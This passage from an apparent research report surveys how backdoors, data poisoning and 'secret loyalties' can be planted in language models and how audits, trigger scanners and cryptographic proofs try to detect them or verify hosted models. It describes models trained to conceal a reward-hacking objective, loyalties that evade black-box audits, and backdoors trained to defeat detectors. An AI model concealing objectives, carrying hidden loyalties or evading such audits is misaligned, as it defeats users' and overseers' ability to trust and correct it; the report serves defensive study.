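The main limitation of a search is that it can't establish that the developer used *only* the published data. A dishonest developer could publish 15 trillion harmless tokens and secretly train on another billion. The published training code wouldn't reveal this if the developer had run a different version. Fully open releases make such a lie riskier, because outsiders can retrain from one published checkpoint towards the next and check whether the result is close to it. To do this, they need to know the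 order in which the data was used in training, which EleutherAI published for its Pythia models. Even then, the developer chooses which checkpoints to publish and can leave out those from the part of the run that used the hidden data.

### Proofs of training

A *proof of training* is supposed to close these gaps, and some versions would work for developers who want to keep their data and weights secret from the public. The basic procedure is:

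1. Before training, the developer publishes hashes of the data (in the order the model will see it), the training code, the settings and the starting weights, which fixes all of them in advance.
2. During training, the developer saves a checkpoint at regular intervals and publishes its hash.
3. After training, an auditor picks some intervals at random. The developer hands over the checkpoint at the start of each one, the data for it, and the checkpoint at the end.
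4. The auditor checks these files against the published hashes, repeats the training for each interval, and sees whether the result matches the second checkpoint, with some allowance for rounding.

Suppose a training run has 1,000 intervals and the auditor repeats 20 chosen at random, using about 2% of the run's computation. If the developer cheated in a tenth of the intervals, the chance of catching at least one is 1 − 0.9<sup>20</sup>, or about 88%. If the developer cheated in only one, the chance falls to 2%. Random checks are therefore good at exposing large lies, such as training on twice as much data as declared, but poor at exposing small ones, and a small amount of data may be enough to plant a backdoor in the weights.

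*Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023) made an early version of this idea more practical. Its method relies on a model being temporarily better at predicting text it has just seen. If a developer says that the model saw certain documents between two checkpoints, an auditor can test whether the later checkpoint shows this effect for those documents, without repeating the training. But the auditor still has to see the data and the weights, which many companies would refuse to share.

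A *zero-knowledge proof* could remove this difficulty. It lets someone prove they did a computation correctly without revealing the secret inputs. But proving a training step takes far longer than performing it. Liang, Guo and colleagues (2026) note in *zkLLMPoT* that a system called Kaizen needs about 15 minutes per step for an image-recognition network with 10 million weights. At that rate, proving a run of 100,000 steps would take almost three years, for a network thousands of times smaller than Apertus.

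*zkLLMPoT*, which came out in October 2026, is much faster because it proves how well the finished model scores on a test instead of proving how it was trained. The auditor first chooses a measure, usually the *loss*, which is lower when the model is better at predicting the next token. The developer then sends the auditor a cryptographic commitment to the weights, which fixes them without revealing them. The auditor chooses the test passages only after receiving the commitment, so the developer can't adjust the model to suit them. Finally, the developer runs the model on the passages and sends the score with a proof that the committed weights produced it.

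The proof represents the model's tables of numbers as polynomials. Two different polynomials of low degree can agree at only a few points, so if the auditor picks a random point from an enormous range and the developer's claim is true there, it is almost certainly true everywhere. The auditor works backwards through the model this way, one layer at a time, until only claims about single points in committed tables, including the weights, remain. Liang and colleagues put the chance that a false score passes at about one in 2<sup>127</sup>, assuming the underlying cryptography is secure.

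They report proving times of 41 to 59 seconds for models with 1.1 to 1.5 billion weights and a test of 512 tokens. A model with 13 billion weights takes 131 seconds. The auditor can check a proof in under half a second. The commitment takes another two to three and a half minutes for the smaller models, but the developer makes it only once for each model. The team estimated these times by measuring the main kinds of operation separately on artificial inputs and adding up the results, rather than by timing complete proofs. The method proves the score of a copy of the model with weights rounded to whole-number values, so the original could score slightly differently.

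More seriously, a score provides little evidence of how the developer arrived at the weights. An auditor can still use it to test some claims about training. If a company says it trained a model further on medical papers, the model should have become better at predicting such papers. In one published case that Liang and colleagues cite, the loss on biomedical text fell from 1.32 to 0.99. An auditor who suspects that the company used a particular book can measure the loss on a passage from it, because an unusually low loss suggests that the model has memorised the text. But a model can learn a famous passage from quotations elsewhere, and it can train on a whole book without memorising any of it.

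Liang and colleagues warn against treating the certificate as a guarantee of a model's safety or origins. A company could train a model on propaganda and prove an excellent score on passages about chemistry without disclosing the propaganda. To detect this, the auditor would have to suspect it already and choose passages that would expose it. Even then, the proof would apply only to the committed weights, and the company could be serving its users a different model.

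## Can hidden behaviour be found once the weights are public?

If a developer publishes a model's weights, outsiders can examine the model even if they can't confirm how the developer trained it. But they can't read weights as they would source code. Someone reading the source code of a login program might find a line that accepts a secret password, whereas no single number in a weights file stands for a password or a politician. The model's behaviour comes from multiplying and adding huge quantities of these numbers.

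*Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (Microsoft, 2026) distinguishes backdoors in a model's weights from ordinary malware, which an attacker can hide in the model's files so that it runs when someone loads them. Virus scanners can look for the malware, but they can't detect a backdoor this way, because the model has learned a rule such as "when this phrase appears, do something harmful" and there is no malicious code to find.

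### What people can do with the weights

Users of a remote chatbot can usually only send inputs and read outputs, which is called *black-box access*. People who download a model have *white-box access*, so they can also examine and change the computation in between.

Anyone with the weights can test the model as often as they like and control the exact text it receives. For example, they can write the start of a reply and have the model finish it, or have the model write the user's next message instead of its own. Either method may bring out material that never appears in normal chat.

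They can also record *activations*, the intermediate numbers that a model computes while producing a reply. A *sparse autoencoder*, a second network that breaks activations down into simpler features, can make them easier to interpret. *LLM Forensics* (2026), by researchers at the French institute Inria, applied this tool to models with 1 and 8 billion weights that switched from English to French or German when a prompt contained certain trigger phrases. Some features separated prompts with the trigger from other prompts almost perfectly. But the researchers already knew the trigger, and the features that detected it didn't necessarily control the switch.

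Finally, people can subtract one version's weights from another's to see what changed, or train the model further in the hope of removing a backdoor they can't find. Further training is unreliable. Microsoft notes that backdoors survived a range of safety training in earlier experiments by Anthropic.

### Secret loyalties

For someone worried about centralised control, the most troubling hidden behaviour is a *secret loyalty*. *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat*, a 2026 position paper, defines a secretly loyal model as one that advances the interests of a particular person or organisation, its *principal*, without its users, operators or auditors knowing. The paper suggests that the principal might be a hostile state or an executive at an AI company.

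*AI-enabled coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025), from the research group Forethought, describes such loyalties as one of three developments that could help a small group seize power. The others are AI workforces loyal only to an institution's leaders, and exclusive access to the most capable systems. The three can combine. A chief executive with exclusive access to AI that excels at research and hacking could use it to give other systems loyalties that nobody else could detect. If armed forces came to rely on those systems, the principal might not need to control all of the forces, since past coups have succeeded with only a few battalions.

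A secret loyalty is part of a model's weights, so running the model locally does not protect against it, and any company that builds a product on the model may inherit it.

In an ordinary backdoor, the attacker chooses the trigger and the response in advance, but a secret loyalty can be much more flexible. Forethought's *A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties* places loyalties on two scales. One runs from a fixed trigger to a continuous reading of the situation, and the other runs from one prescribed action to whatever the model judges useful. A model with a secret loyalty may therefore have no trigger phrase for an auditor to find.

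The position paper also cites a deployed frontier model that systematically consulted one person's views before answering some politically sensitive questions. An audit should catch this sort of behaviour, although it doesn't prove that anyone trained the model to be loyal.

### Planting a backdoor through training data

People other than the developer could also plant hidden behaviour, because models learn from web pages that almost anyone can write. Researchers from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute measured how many malicious documents an attacker would need (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025, *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*). They trained 72 models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion weights, and mixed in 100, 250 or 500 documents that taught the model to produce gibberish after a certain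 phrase.

Poisoning worked at every model size with 250 documents, but not with 100, even though the largest models saw more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. For a model with 13 billion weights, the 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training text. Large models would be very hard to poison if an attacker needed a fixed percentage of the data, as it had been natural to assume.

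The team didn't test whether the backdoors would survive the later training that turns a raw model into a chatbot. Gibberish is also a very simple response. In *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, Lamerton and Roger (2026) used fewer than 900 examples to train a model to respond to a fixed phrase with a fixed sentence. They used about 60,000 conversations to give the same model a loyalty to a particular politician, and it still acted on that loyalty in only about 70% of the situations meant to bring it out. So a developer is in a much better position to plant a loyalty than a stranger, who might manage a crude backdoor with a few hundred web pages.

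### Auditing games

Researchers can measure how well audits work by hiding something in a model and asking other people to find it. In the best-known case, Marks and colleagues (2025) trained a model to pursue high scores in training at the expense of what the scores are supposed to measure, an objective called *reward hacking*, and to conceal this objective. Four teams who didn't know the objective investigated the model, and three found it, as Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) recount in *AuditBench*.

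The teams had different levels of access. According to Lamerton and Roger's summary of the experiment, direct questions never exposed the objective under realistic conditions, but sparse autoencoders could recover it. Marks and colleagues also introduced a technique in which the model writes the user's messages, which may expose things it has learned to hide in its own replies.

Three out of four is encouraging, but the test covered only one model with one objective, and the teams couldn't repeat it once they knew the answer. Sheshadri and colleagues built a repeatable version. They trained copies of Llama 3.3, which has 70 billion weights, to each have one of 14 hidden behaviours, including flattery, scepticism about AI regulation and a subtle preference for Russia's geopolitical interests. They varied the training methods and made the copies resist questions about the behaviour. An AI agent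 then investigated each copy and submitted ten guesses, and a run counted as a success if any guess was right.

| Tool the agent had besides ordinary chat | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Having the model continue raw text | 58.0% |
| Having the model write the user's messages | 53.2% |
| Having the model finish a reply already begun | 51.6% |
| Adjusting activations to encourage honesty | 22.3% |

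The three successful tools in the table used a second AI model to generate a wide range of prompts. Without that model, the same techniques were no better than ordinary chat. The attempt to encourage honesty backfired because the altered models often reported faults they didn't have, so the agent pursued false leads.

Sheshadri and colleagues classify the three best tools as black-box because none of them looks at activations. Access to the weights still helps, because all three tools require control over the raw text that enters the model. Anyone who downloads the weights has that control, but an ordinary chat website doesn't provide it. Looking at activations sometimes helped too. In one group of models sceptical about AI regulation, the agent succeeded in 1 of 16 runs with chat alone and in 8 of 16 with a sparse autoencoder, although it succeeded in 15 of 16 with each of two text-based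 tools.

The success rate depended heavily on how the researchers had planted and concealed the behaviour. Across all the tools, it averaged 51.3% for the easiest group of models and 22.2% for the hardest. In the hardest group, no tool beat ordinary chat by more than about two percentage points. A real auditor wouldn't know which group a suspect model resembled, and would have to work out which of the ten guesses was right. However, the agent ran on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from 2025, and a stronger model would probably do better.

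Lamerton and Roger's results are more worrying. Their models, which had 1.5 to 32 billion weights, encouraged users to take extreme action on behalf of one politician, but only when the user already held suitable extreme views. Otherwise they behaved normally. Five black-box methods, such as questioning the model directly and having it finish a reply, detected the loyalty 0% of the time when the auditor didn't know which politician to ask about, even if the auditor knew what kind of user would trigger it. When the auditor knew the politician, the best method detected the loyalty 17% of the time on one model.

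An auditor could instead try every plausible politician in every plausible situation. Testing 200 politicians in 50 situations, with 20 conversations for each pair, would take 200,000 conversations. Lamerton and Roger consider brute force computationally prohibitive. A government laboratory could perhaps run that many for an important model, but its list might leave out the right politician. It would also face false alarms, because when auditors pressed hard enough, the smallest untampered model gave loyal-looking answers 70% of the time.

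Lamerton and Roger tested only black-box methods, and Forethought still lists as an open question whether researchers can detect secret loyalties by examining a model's internals. Access to the training data helped more. When an eighth of the data was malicious, an AI reviewer rated 7 of 100 randomly chosen conversations at its highest level of concern, and 5 of those were malicious.

### Searching for triggers

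Detection works better for fixed triggers. Microsoft built a scanner for models with 270 million to 14 billion weights, based on three regularities:

- A trigger draws an unusual share of the model's *attention*, the mechanism that determines which parts of the input most influence the next word.
- Given little more than the formatting markers that surround a chat message, a backdoored model tends to repeat fragments of the data that planted the backdoor, sometimes including the trigger.
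- Part of the trigger, or a corrupted version, is often enough to set the backdoor off.

The scanner collects the leaked text, picks out suspicious phrases and ranks them by how the model responds to them. According to AI News' *Microsoft unveils method to detect sleeper agent backdoors*, it caught 36 of 41 backdoors that produced a fixed response (88%) and raised no false alarms on 13 clean models. With so few clean models tested, the true rate of false alarms could be as high as about 20%.

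Microsoft acknowledges that the scanner has more trouble with open-ended responses, which would include most loyalties. Broad triggers are a problem too. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) studied a backdoor triggered by obsessive enthusiasm for Harry Potter rather than by a fixed phrase. To test whether the trigger would leak, the study had the model write 512 passages without a prompt. Only one passage related to the backdoor, and that passage wouldn't have triggered it.

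Repeating a weak test can make it more likely to find a backdoor. *An Empirical Study of Output-to-Input Loops for Black-Box Backdoor Detection* (2026) describes a search that feeds a model's output back to it as the next input. Across six open-weight models, the search found triggers in 23 of 1,067 attempts on backdoored versions and raised 2 false alarms in 1,185 attempts on clean ones. If attempts were independent and these rates held for every model, 100 attempts would expose a backdoor about 89% of the time and raise at least one false alarm on about 16% of clean models. Someone would therefore have to check each reported trigger.

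Some triggers can be found without running the model. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (Khilar, 2026) describes a method that takes the difference in weights between a trusted model and a suspect version that someone has trained further, then measures how strongly that difference acts on each token in the vocabulary. Most of the tokens this picks up are unrelated to a trigger, because any further training of the same model tends to amplify the same tokens. Khilar therefore compares the suspect with several clean versions and looks for a token that stands out only in the suspect. In one test the trigger was "Quartz ledger:", and the method ranked "ledger" first out of 49,152 tokens.

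Khilar's method ranked part of the trigger first for all 14 ordinary backdoors tested in two small models. But when Khilar trained a backdoored model to pass this test, the method failed every time, and the backdoor worked as well as before. The method also needs an earlier version of the model that the auditor trusts, to subtract from the version being checked. That requirement is reasonable when a stranger has modified a well-known model, but if the suspect is the original developer, there may be no trusted version.

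Someone who runs a model privately can also watch for triggers during use. On Llama 3.1 8B, the method in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* (2026) achieved an AUROC between 0.987 and 0.992, meaning it would rate a random triggered input as more suspicious than a random normal one about 99% of the time. Such monitoring can help contain a backdoor that an earlier inspection missed, but it can't show in advance that the model is free of backdoors.

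### Backdoors that no efficient test can find

Better tools may not be enough, because in some networks an attacker can hide a backdoor from every efficient test. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) proved this in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*. In their example, a bank hires a company to train a model to approve or reject loans. The company delivers an accurate model but keeps a secret key, which lets it get any application approved by making a tiny change, perhaps to the last digits of the loan amount.

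The first construction works on any model but hides the backdoor only from black-box tests. The company adds a component that checks whether part of the input is a valid digital signature and, if so, overrides the model's answer. The bank could run tests for centuries without producing a valid signature by chance. Someone who examined the network might notice the extra component but still couldn't find an input that activates it.

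The second construction defeats an auditor who has all the weights and the training data. It applies to a simple network that computes

output = sign of Σ w<sub>i</sub> cos(2π(g<sub>i</sub> · x + b<sub>i</sub>))

Here x is the input. A positive output means approve and a negative output means reject. The numbers g<sub>i</sub> and b<sub>i</sub> are random, and training sets only the weights w<sub>i</sub>. A dishonest trainer chooses the random numbers so that adding one secret vector to x shifts every cosine by about half a cycle. Since cos(θ + π) = −cos θ, every term changes sign, so the answer flips.

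The numbers look random to anyone without the secret vector. An efficient test that could distinguish them from random numbers would also solve certain problems about lattices (regular grids of points in many dimensions). Cryptographers believe these problems cannot be solved efficiently and use them as a basis for modern encryption. The theorem depends on that belief, which nobody has proved.

A proof of training can miss this kind of backdoor, because the dishonest trainer uses the agreed method on the agreed data and tampers only with the random numbers at the start. An auditor who repeated the training from the same numbers would confirm every step. To prevent the tampering, the auditor could supply the random numbers, or several parties could generate them together.

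The theorem doesn't show that anyone can plant undetectable backdoors in ordinary language models. The random numbers in Goldwasser and colleagues' network stay fixed, but developers normally start with random weights and adjust them over many rounds of training, which might destroy the hidden pattern. The team therefore called its construction a proof of concept.

Later work has extended the result without closing this gap. In *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*, Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026) prove that, for networks with many layers, the weights of backdoored and honest models can be so similar statistically that even unlimited computing power would barely help to tell them apart. But their method also needs a first layer of fixed random numbers, which ordinary language models don't have. Their key is more limited too, since it only lets its holder find very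 different inputs that the network treats as nearly identical. *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space* (2026) tries to adapt the idea to modern networks, but the 2022 proofs no longer apply there, so it can only conjecture that no practical test would work.

Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, points out that an attack limited to poisoning the training data succeeds only if the model learns the rule that separates triggers from other inputs. If the model can learn that rule from the attacker's examples, so can a defender with white-box access and as many examples.

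Kaneko tested this on four models with 7 to 9 billion weights. With an easy rule, the attacker's models were 86% to 94% accurate and the defender's were 85% to 93% accurate. With a rule based on a hard cryptographic problem, both were about 50% accurate, no better than guessing.

This is reassuring about strangers who post malicious web pages, but less so about developers. The defender needs examples of the trigger, so somebody must already have noticed the backdoor. A developer can also alter the weights directly or choose their starting values, and Kaneko's theorem covers neither case.

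It is sometimes possible to remove a backdoor without detecting it. *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer et al., 2024) proves that this can work when the correct answers have a suitable mathematical structure, which answers to political questions presumably lack.

### What a clean result is worth

Suppose an auditor thinks there is a 10% chance that a model contains a backdoor. If a scanner that catches 88% of backdoors and never raises a false alarm finds nothing, the auditor should lower that estimate to about 1.3%. If the test catches only 22% of hidden behaviours, the average for the hardest models in AuditBench, a clean result lowers the estimate only to about 8%. If the attacker has prepared for the test so that it can't detect the backdoor, a clean result leaves the estimate at 10%.

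The auditor rarely knows which of these cases applies. Researchers measure detection rates on backdoors they planted themselves, and *Rethinking Backdoor Detection Evaluation for Language Models* shows that these rates depend heavily on how intensively the attacker trained the model. A developer can also run a public scanner before releasing a model and keep training until the scanner finds nothing, much as Khilar did. A clean scan is therefore fairly good evidence that a stranger hasn't planted a crude backdoor, but rather weak evidence that a capable developer hasn't carefully hidden a loyalty.

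Publishing the weights does let outside researchers examine the same file again years later with better tools, as AISLE did with OpenSSL's code. A developer who hides a loyalty in public weights therefore has to evade future detection methods as well as current ones.

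## Can users check which model a remote service is running?

Anyone can inspect a public weights file, but most users of open models pay a company to run the model for them, often through a reseller that passes requests among dozens of such companies. *One Token Is Enough* (Bruckner, 2026) points out that the customer sends the name of a model and receives text, with no proof that the named model wrote it. If the provider runs something else, this is called *model substitution*.

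Providers that serve something other than the advertised model usually do so to save money. A model with 70 billion weights takes up about 140 gigabytes if each weight is a 16-bit number, but 35 gigabytes at 4 bits. Rounding the weights to fewer bits, called *quantisation*, therefore lets a provider use fewer chips. The provider could also switch to a smaller or older model. But it could just as easily serve a copy retrained to avoid a political topic, and users would find that equally hard to detect.

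There is evidence of substitution in practice. Bruckner cites a study by Gao and colleagues, who found that 11 of 31 commercial services offering Llama models produced text statistically incompatible with the published weights. Some differences are accidental. Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues (2025), in *DiFR*, mention a bug at Anthropic that went undetected for weeks and sometimes put Thai or Chinese characters in replies to English prompts.

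Public weights make substitution much easier to catch, because testers can run the real model themselves and compare it with the service. They can't do this when the weights are secret, which is one reason outsiders would have struggled to detect the hidden limits on Claude Fable 5. Even with public weights, testers see very little of the service itself. *Auditor-Assisted Summary-Channel Verification for Hosted LLM Identity Substitution* (2026) notes that many proposed checks require the model's internal activations or an honest provider's help, which ordinary customers don't have.

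### Judging a service by its replies

The simplest test is to ask the model what it is. Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, tried this on several open models. The models usually gave the right family name, but correctly reported their size or compression less than 5% of the time. A system prompt telling a model it was Llama generally made it identify itself as Llama.

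Cai and colleagues also trained classifiers to identify models by their writing style. In earlier work, similar classifiers had distinguished unrelated models with about 98% accuracy, and larger models from smaller ones in the same family with about 80% accuracy. The new classifiers distinguished a model from its 8-bit version with only about 50% accuracy, no better than guessing. Test scores didn't help much either, since Llama 3 70B scored 78.2% on a broad multiple-choice test and its 8-bit version scored 77.8%.

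*Model equality testing* is more sensitive. The tester sends the same prompts repeatedly to the service and to a local copy of the model, then counts how often two replies have the same token in the same position. If both sets of replies come from the same model, a reply from the service should match a local reply about as often as two local replies match each other. The tester then shuffles the two sets together and measures again to see how much difference chance alone could produce.

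This test rarely detected 8-bit compression in smaller models. It did better on larger ones, but performed poorly when Cai and colleagues simulated a provider that randomly mixed replies from the compressed and uncompressed versions. When 20% of the replies came from the compressed version, the test flagged the provider about 5% of the time, which is how often it would flag an honest one.

A provider can also look for prompts that seem to come from a tester, such as well-known exam questions, and send only those to the advertised model. Cai and colleagues found that the probabilities a model assigns to each token were stronger evidence of which model was running, but providers can withhold these. Anthropic, Mistral and Amazon's Bedrock service didn't offer them in March 2025.

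### When a provider cheats only some of the time

Suppose a provider diverts 5% of requests, chosen at random, to a cheaper model. The chance that none of a tester's n requests is diverted is 0.95<sup>n</sup>. For 59 requests this is 4.8%, so the tester has a 95% chance of hitting at least one diverted request. If the provider diverts only 1%, the tester needs 299 requests for the same chance.

A tester whose request is diverted may not notice, because a single reply from a decent substitute looks normal. Honest providers also use different settings. Each chooses its own *temperature*, which controls how random the model's choice of words is, and some discourage repetition or add a system prompt, usually without documenting any of this. A careless tester would mistake these differences for fraud, and they may explain why some of the 11 services failed Gao and colleagues' test.

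*API-TAIL* (Mei, Tian and colleagues, October 2026) describes a way to allow for such settings. An honest provider's settings tend to shift all of a service's replies together, whereas a substitute model produces individual replies that stand out. The tester runs the genuine model over each reply to measure how surprising the text is, relative to what that model would typically write. The tester then finds the temperature at which these scores balance out across the whole batch, which removes most of the shared shift, and counts the replies that are still more than three standard deviations too surprising.

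Honest settings produce several such outliers in a batch of 200 replies, although in theory there would usually be none. Mei and colleagues therefore simulated 16 to 19 legitimate configurations for each kind of audit and set a threshold that covered them all, which was between 5 and 8 outliers. On 26 honest services, the highest false alarm rate was 6.9%. A 200-query audit cost less than 16 cents in fees and took two to eight minutes on one graphics chip.

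The table shows how often such an audit caught a dishonest provider when replies were limited to 400 tokens. The advertised models were Qwen3.8-27B, from the Chinese company Alibaba, and Google's Gemma-4-31B.

| Advertised model | Substitute | 5% diverted | 10% diverted | 25% diverted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B | DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 94% | 100% | 100% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 74% | 100% | 100% |
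| Qwen3.8-27B | Qwen3.6-27B, from an outside host | 19% | 69% | 98% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | Qwen3.6-27B, from its developer | 0% | 0% | 7% |
| Gemma-4-31B | Gemma-4-26B-A4B | 95% | 100% | 100% |

If a provider diverted 5% of requests to a substitute model, 200 queries would include about ten diverted requests on average, and almost certainly at least one. Yet the chance of catching the provider ranged from 0% to 95%, depending on the substitute. The previous release of the same model was the hardest to detect, and it is also a natural choice for a provider hoping to go unnoticed. With 10% of requests diverted, doubling the queries to 400 raised the chance of detecting that release from 69% to 93% when an outside host served it, but the chance stayed at 0% when its developer served it.

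These results are still much better than those of older tests. In the short-reply audits, with the same allowance for honest settings, model equality testing and a related method detected none of the providers that diverted 10% of requests.

API-TAIL is a poor test for compression, partly because Mei and colleagues included compressed versions among the legitimate configurations. In audits with replies of up to 30 tokens, it flagged services with 4-bit weights at most 1.3% of the time. One service openly added its own system prompt, and API-TAIL flagged it in 79% of short-reply audits and 99% of long-reply ones. The method can therefore detect a provider's hidden instructions as well as a substitute model, but the tester would have to investigate further to tell which caused the flag.

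These figures hold only if the provider diverts requests at random. Suppose it diverts only questions about an election, and these make up 5% of its traffic. A tester who sends 59 coding questions, or even 59,000, has no chance of hitting a diverted request. Or suppose the provider picks 5% of its customers and diverts everything they send. A tester with one randomly assigned account then has a 95% chance of never seeing the substitute model, however many queries they make.

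A provider that wants to censor or mislead has reason to single out particular people or subjects, while one that only wants to save money has little. Testers can ask about sensitive subjects from many accounts, but they have to guess which subjects and what kind of customer the provider might target. It would be better if the people affected could check the replies they received.

### Rerunning the model with the same random numbers

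Users can't verify a model by giving the same prompt to a trusted copy and comparing the replies word for word, because models choose their words partly at random. Cai and colleagues turned the randomness off and sent 100 prompts to commercial services, but the replies never exactly matched those from their local copies. Part of the reason is probably the rounding differences that also make training hard to repeat.

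Karvonen and colleagues deal with both problems. A computer generates "random" numbers from a starting value called a *seed*, and the same seed always gives the same numbers. When a language model writes, it gives every possible next token a score. In the common sampling method that Karvonen and colleagues studied, the software adds a random number to each score and picks the token with the highest total. Anyone who knows the seed can therefore work out almost exactly what the real model should have written. Their main method, Token-DiFR, works as follows:

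1. The user sends a prompt and a seed, and the provider returns a reply.
2. A checker feeds the prompt and the reply to a trusted copy of the model, which computes the scores for every position in one pass. This is usually several times faster than writing the reply.
3. The checker recreates the random numbers from the seed, adds them to the scores and finds the token that the trusted copy would have picked at each position.
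4. If the provider's token is the same, the checker records a zero. Otherwise the checker records the gap between the two tokens' totals.
5. The checker averages these numbers over many tokens and compares the result with averages from honest runs on various machines.

For example, suppose the trusted copy gives "large" a total of 9.20 and "big" 9.19. If the provider's reply has "big", the gap is 0.01, which rounding could easily explain. If "big" had a total of only 5.2, the gap would be 4, and rounding would be a very unlikely explanation. Honest providers matched the trusted copy on more than 98% of tokens.

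Karvonen and colleagues measure success by *AUC*, also called AUROC, the score used for backdoor monitoring. Here it is the chance that a random batch of text from a dishonest provider looks more suspicious than one from an honest provider. Guessing scores 0.5, and a perfect test scores 1. Token-DiFR detected 4-bit compression with an AUC above 0.999 within 300 tokens, or roughly 200 words.

This figure slightly overstates how useful the test is in practice, because AUC averages the detection rate over all false alarm rates, including high ones, and someone who accuses a company of fraud wants very few false alarms. When Karvonen and colleagues considered only thresholds with false alarm rates below 1%, the score fell to 0.977 at 300 tokens and reached 1.000 at 1,000 tokens. A milder shortcut, in which the provider compresses only the model's stored working data for the conversation to 8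 bits, took up to 10,000 tokens to detect reliably. These results are for the hardest of the three models tested.

Token-DiFR needs so much text because a compressed model usually picks the same word as the original. A second method, Activation-DiFR, uses activations, which compression disturbs even when the final word is the same. The provider combines the thousands of activations for a token into a fingerprint of perhaps eight numbers, using random multipliers that both sides generate from a shared seed, and sends it with the reply. The checker computes the trusted copy's fingerprint and measures the distance between the two. This method detected 4-bit compression with an AUC above 0.999 from only two tokens.

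However, Activation-DiFR is much weaker against censorship. The fingerprint shows that the real model processed the text, but not that it wrote it. A provider could have another model or a person write the reply, then run it through the real model and send a valid fingerprint. The extra computing would deter a provider trying to save money, but probably not one trying to control what users read. Token-DiFR is better at catching this substitution, since the reply is unlikely to match what the real model would have written using the seed.

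Token-DiFR also makes it harder for a provider to treat testers differently. Users can send a seed with every request and wait until the replies arrive to decide which to check, so the provider can't tell which ones will be checked. A journalist who suspects that a service changes its answers about an election can check those answers directly.

To do so, the journalist needs the model's public weights, a provider that accepts seeds, and details of how the provider picks tokens. A version of the check without seeds already works if the user sets the temperature to zero, which turns off the randomness. However, a dishonest provider could serve the real model at that setting and a substitute at all others.

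Karvonen and colleagues tried the temperature-zero version on five companies serving Llama 3.1 8B, collecting about 500,000 tokens from each. The results for Groq and Silicon Flow were consistent with what those companies advertised. The other three diverged more from the reference model. Two of them used an older conversation format with an older system prompt, which probably explained much of the difference. The checker therefore needs to know exactly what text the provider feeds into the model, including any system prompt.

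### Proving that the model wrote the reply

A *zero-knowledge proof of inference* could verify replies from secret models too, without users having to run the model. It relies on the same kind of cryptography as Liang and colleagues' proofs of test scores. First, the provider publishes a commitment to its weights. For each request, it runs the model and returns the reply with a proof that the committed weights produced it from the user's prompt. The user's computer checks the proof against the commitment. A provider that used different weights would have practically no chance of producing a proof that passed.

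If the weights are public, anyone can check that the commitment is to the right model. If they are secret, a valid proof shows only that the reply came from the committed weights. This is still useful, because a provider that gave everyone the same commitment couldn't secretly serve a different model to one group of users. An auditor could also test the committed weights for fairness, and proofs would then show that customers were getting the model that passed. *zkComposer* (Sanjaya, Giannoula and colleagues, 2026) gives this as a reason for wanting such proofs.

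The main obstacle has been speed. In 2024, a system called zkLLM could prove a single inference by a model with 13 billion weights in under 15 minutes, according to Solberg (2026), in *Sable*. Several newer systems are slow even for models as small as GPT-2:

- *Bits Under ZK-LLM* (2026) reports an average of 104 seconds on an ordinary processor for the smallest version of GPT-2 with 16 tokens of text, and 526 seconds for a larger one.
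- Sanjaya and colleagues found that an existing system, also without graphics chips, took 147.7 seconds to prove 64 tokens that the model had processed in less than a tenth of a second. By splitting the proof into parts that can run at the same time, they made it up to 6.84 times faster.
- Wang (2026), in *NanoZK*, projects about 14 minutes for the smallest GPT-2 if a graphics chip proves its 12 layers one after another. Wang considers live conversation out of scope and recommends the method for medical and legal decisions and for audits after the fact.

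Solberg's system, Sable, which came out in November 2026, is far faster. On a single graphics chip, it proves 4,096 tokens from a model with 32 billion weights in 92.5 seconds, for about 6.4 cents. The proof is about 135 megabytes, and the user needs about another 19 seconds to check it.

Sable avoids disputes over rounding by proving the output of a modified model that uses only whole numbers, so the provider has to serve that version. In a test on Wikipedia text, the modified model's top choice for the next token matched the original's 86.3% of the time. Each proof also reveals a little about the weights because it is not zero-knowledge. Solberg calculates that about 20,000 proofs would leak a secret model, so the system is meant for open-weight models.

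Other systems make different compromises. Solberg describes FlashProve, from Anthropic, which hides the weights and has handled a Llama model with 400 billion of them. But by default, each proof covers only one token, and it doesn't check the random choice of words. *Seal, Then Sample* (2026) handled a Llama model with 70 billion weights, in just one run, by proving only a sample of the model's layers. A provider that altered a single layer could go undetected if that layer wasn't sampled.

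*Beyond Training* (Ansari, September 2026) rated zero-knowledge proofs of inference as "Requires R&D", meaning roughly five to ten years from use. It found no such product from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google or Amazon in documentation from May, and judged the overhead to be orders of magnitude too high for the most advanced models. Sable suggests that this assessment is too pessimistic for open models of moderate size. But a Sable proof takes 41 to 50 times as long as computing the same tokens, which is too much computation to do for every reply.

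Providers may not need to prove every reply. If users could receive replies and then demand proofs for 1% of them, the provider's total computing would rise by about 40% to 50%. If a provider sent a random 5% of requests to a substitute model, demanding proofs for 59 randomly chosen replies would give a 95% chance of catching it, however well the substitute imitated the real model, because the substitute's replies would have no valid proofs. Diverting only particular people's requests wouldn't help the provider much either, since those people could demand proofs of their own replies. The provider could refuse or blame a technical fault, but they would know it had failed to provide a proof.

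A proof covers only the step from prompt to reply. If the provider adds a secret system prompt, users can't tell whether the model was instructed to avoid a subject, even if they can confirm which weights it used. They also can't tell whether the provider saved their conversation, because copying it changes neither the reply nor the proof.

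## Can anyone confirm that a cloud AI service is not recording its users?

When someone sends a question to a chatbot, the app encrypts it, so anyone who taps the connection sees only scrambled text. The company's server then decrypts it, because an ordinary model can't work on scrambled text. Encryption protects data in storage or in transit, but it "does nothing for data in use" (Schneier, 2025, *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves*). Any program that handles the decrypted question can save a copy.

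### What providers keep and who can get it

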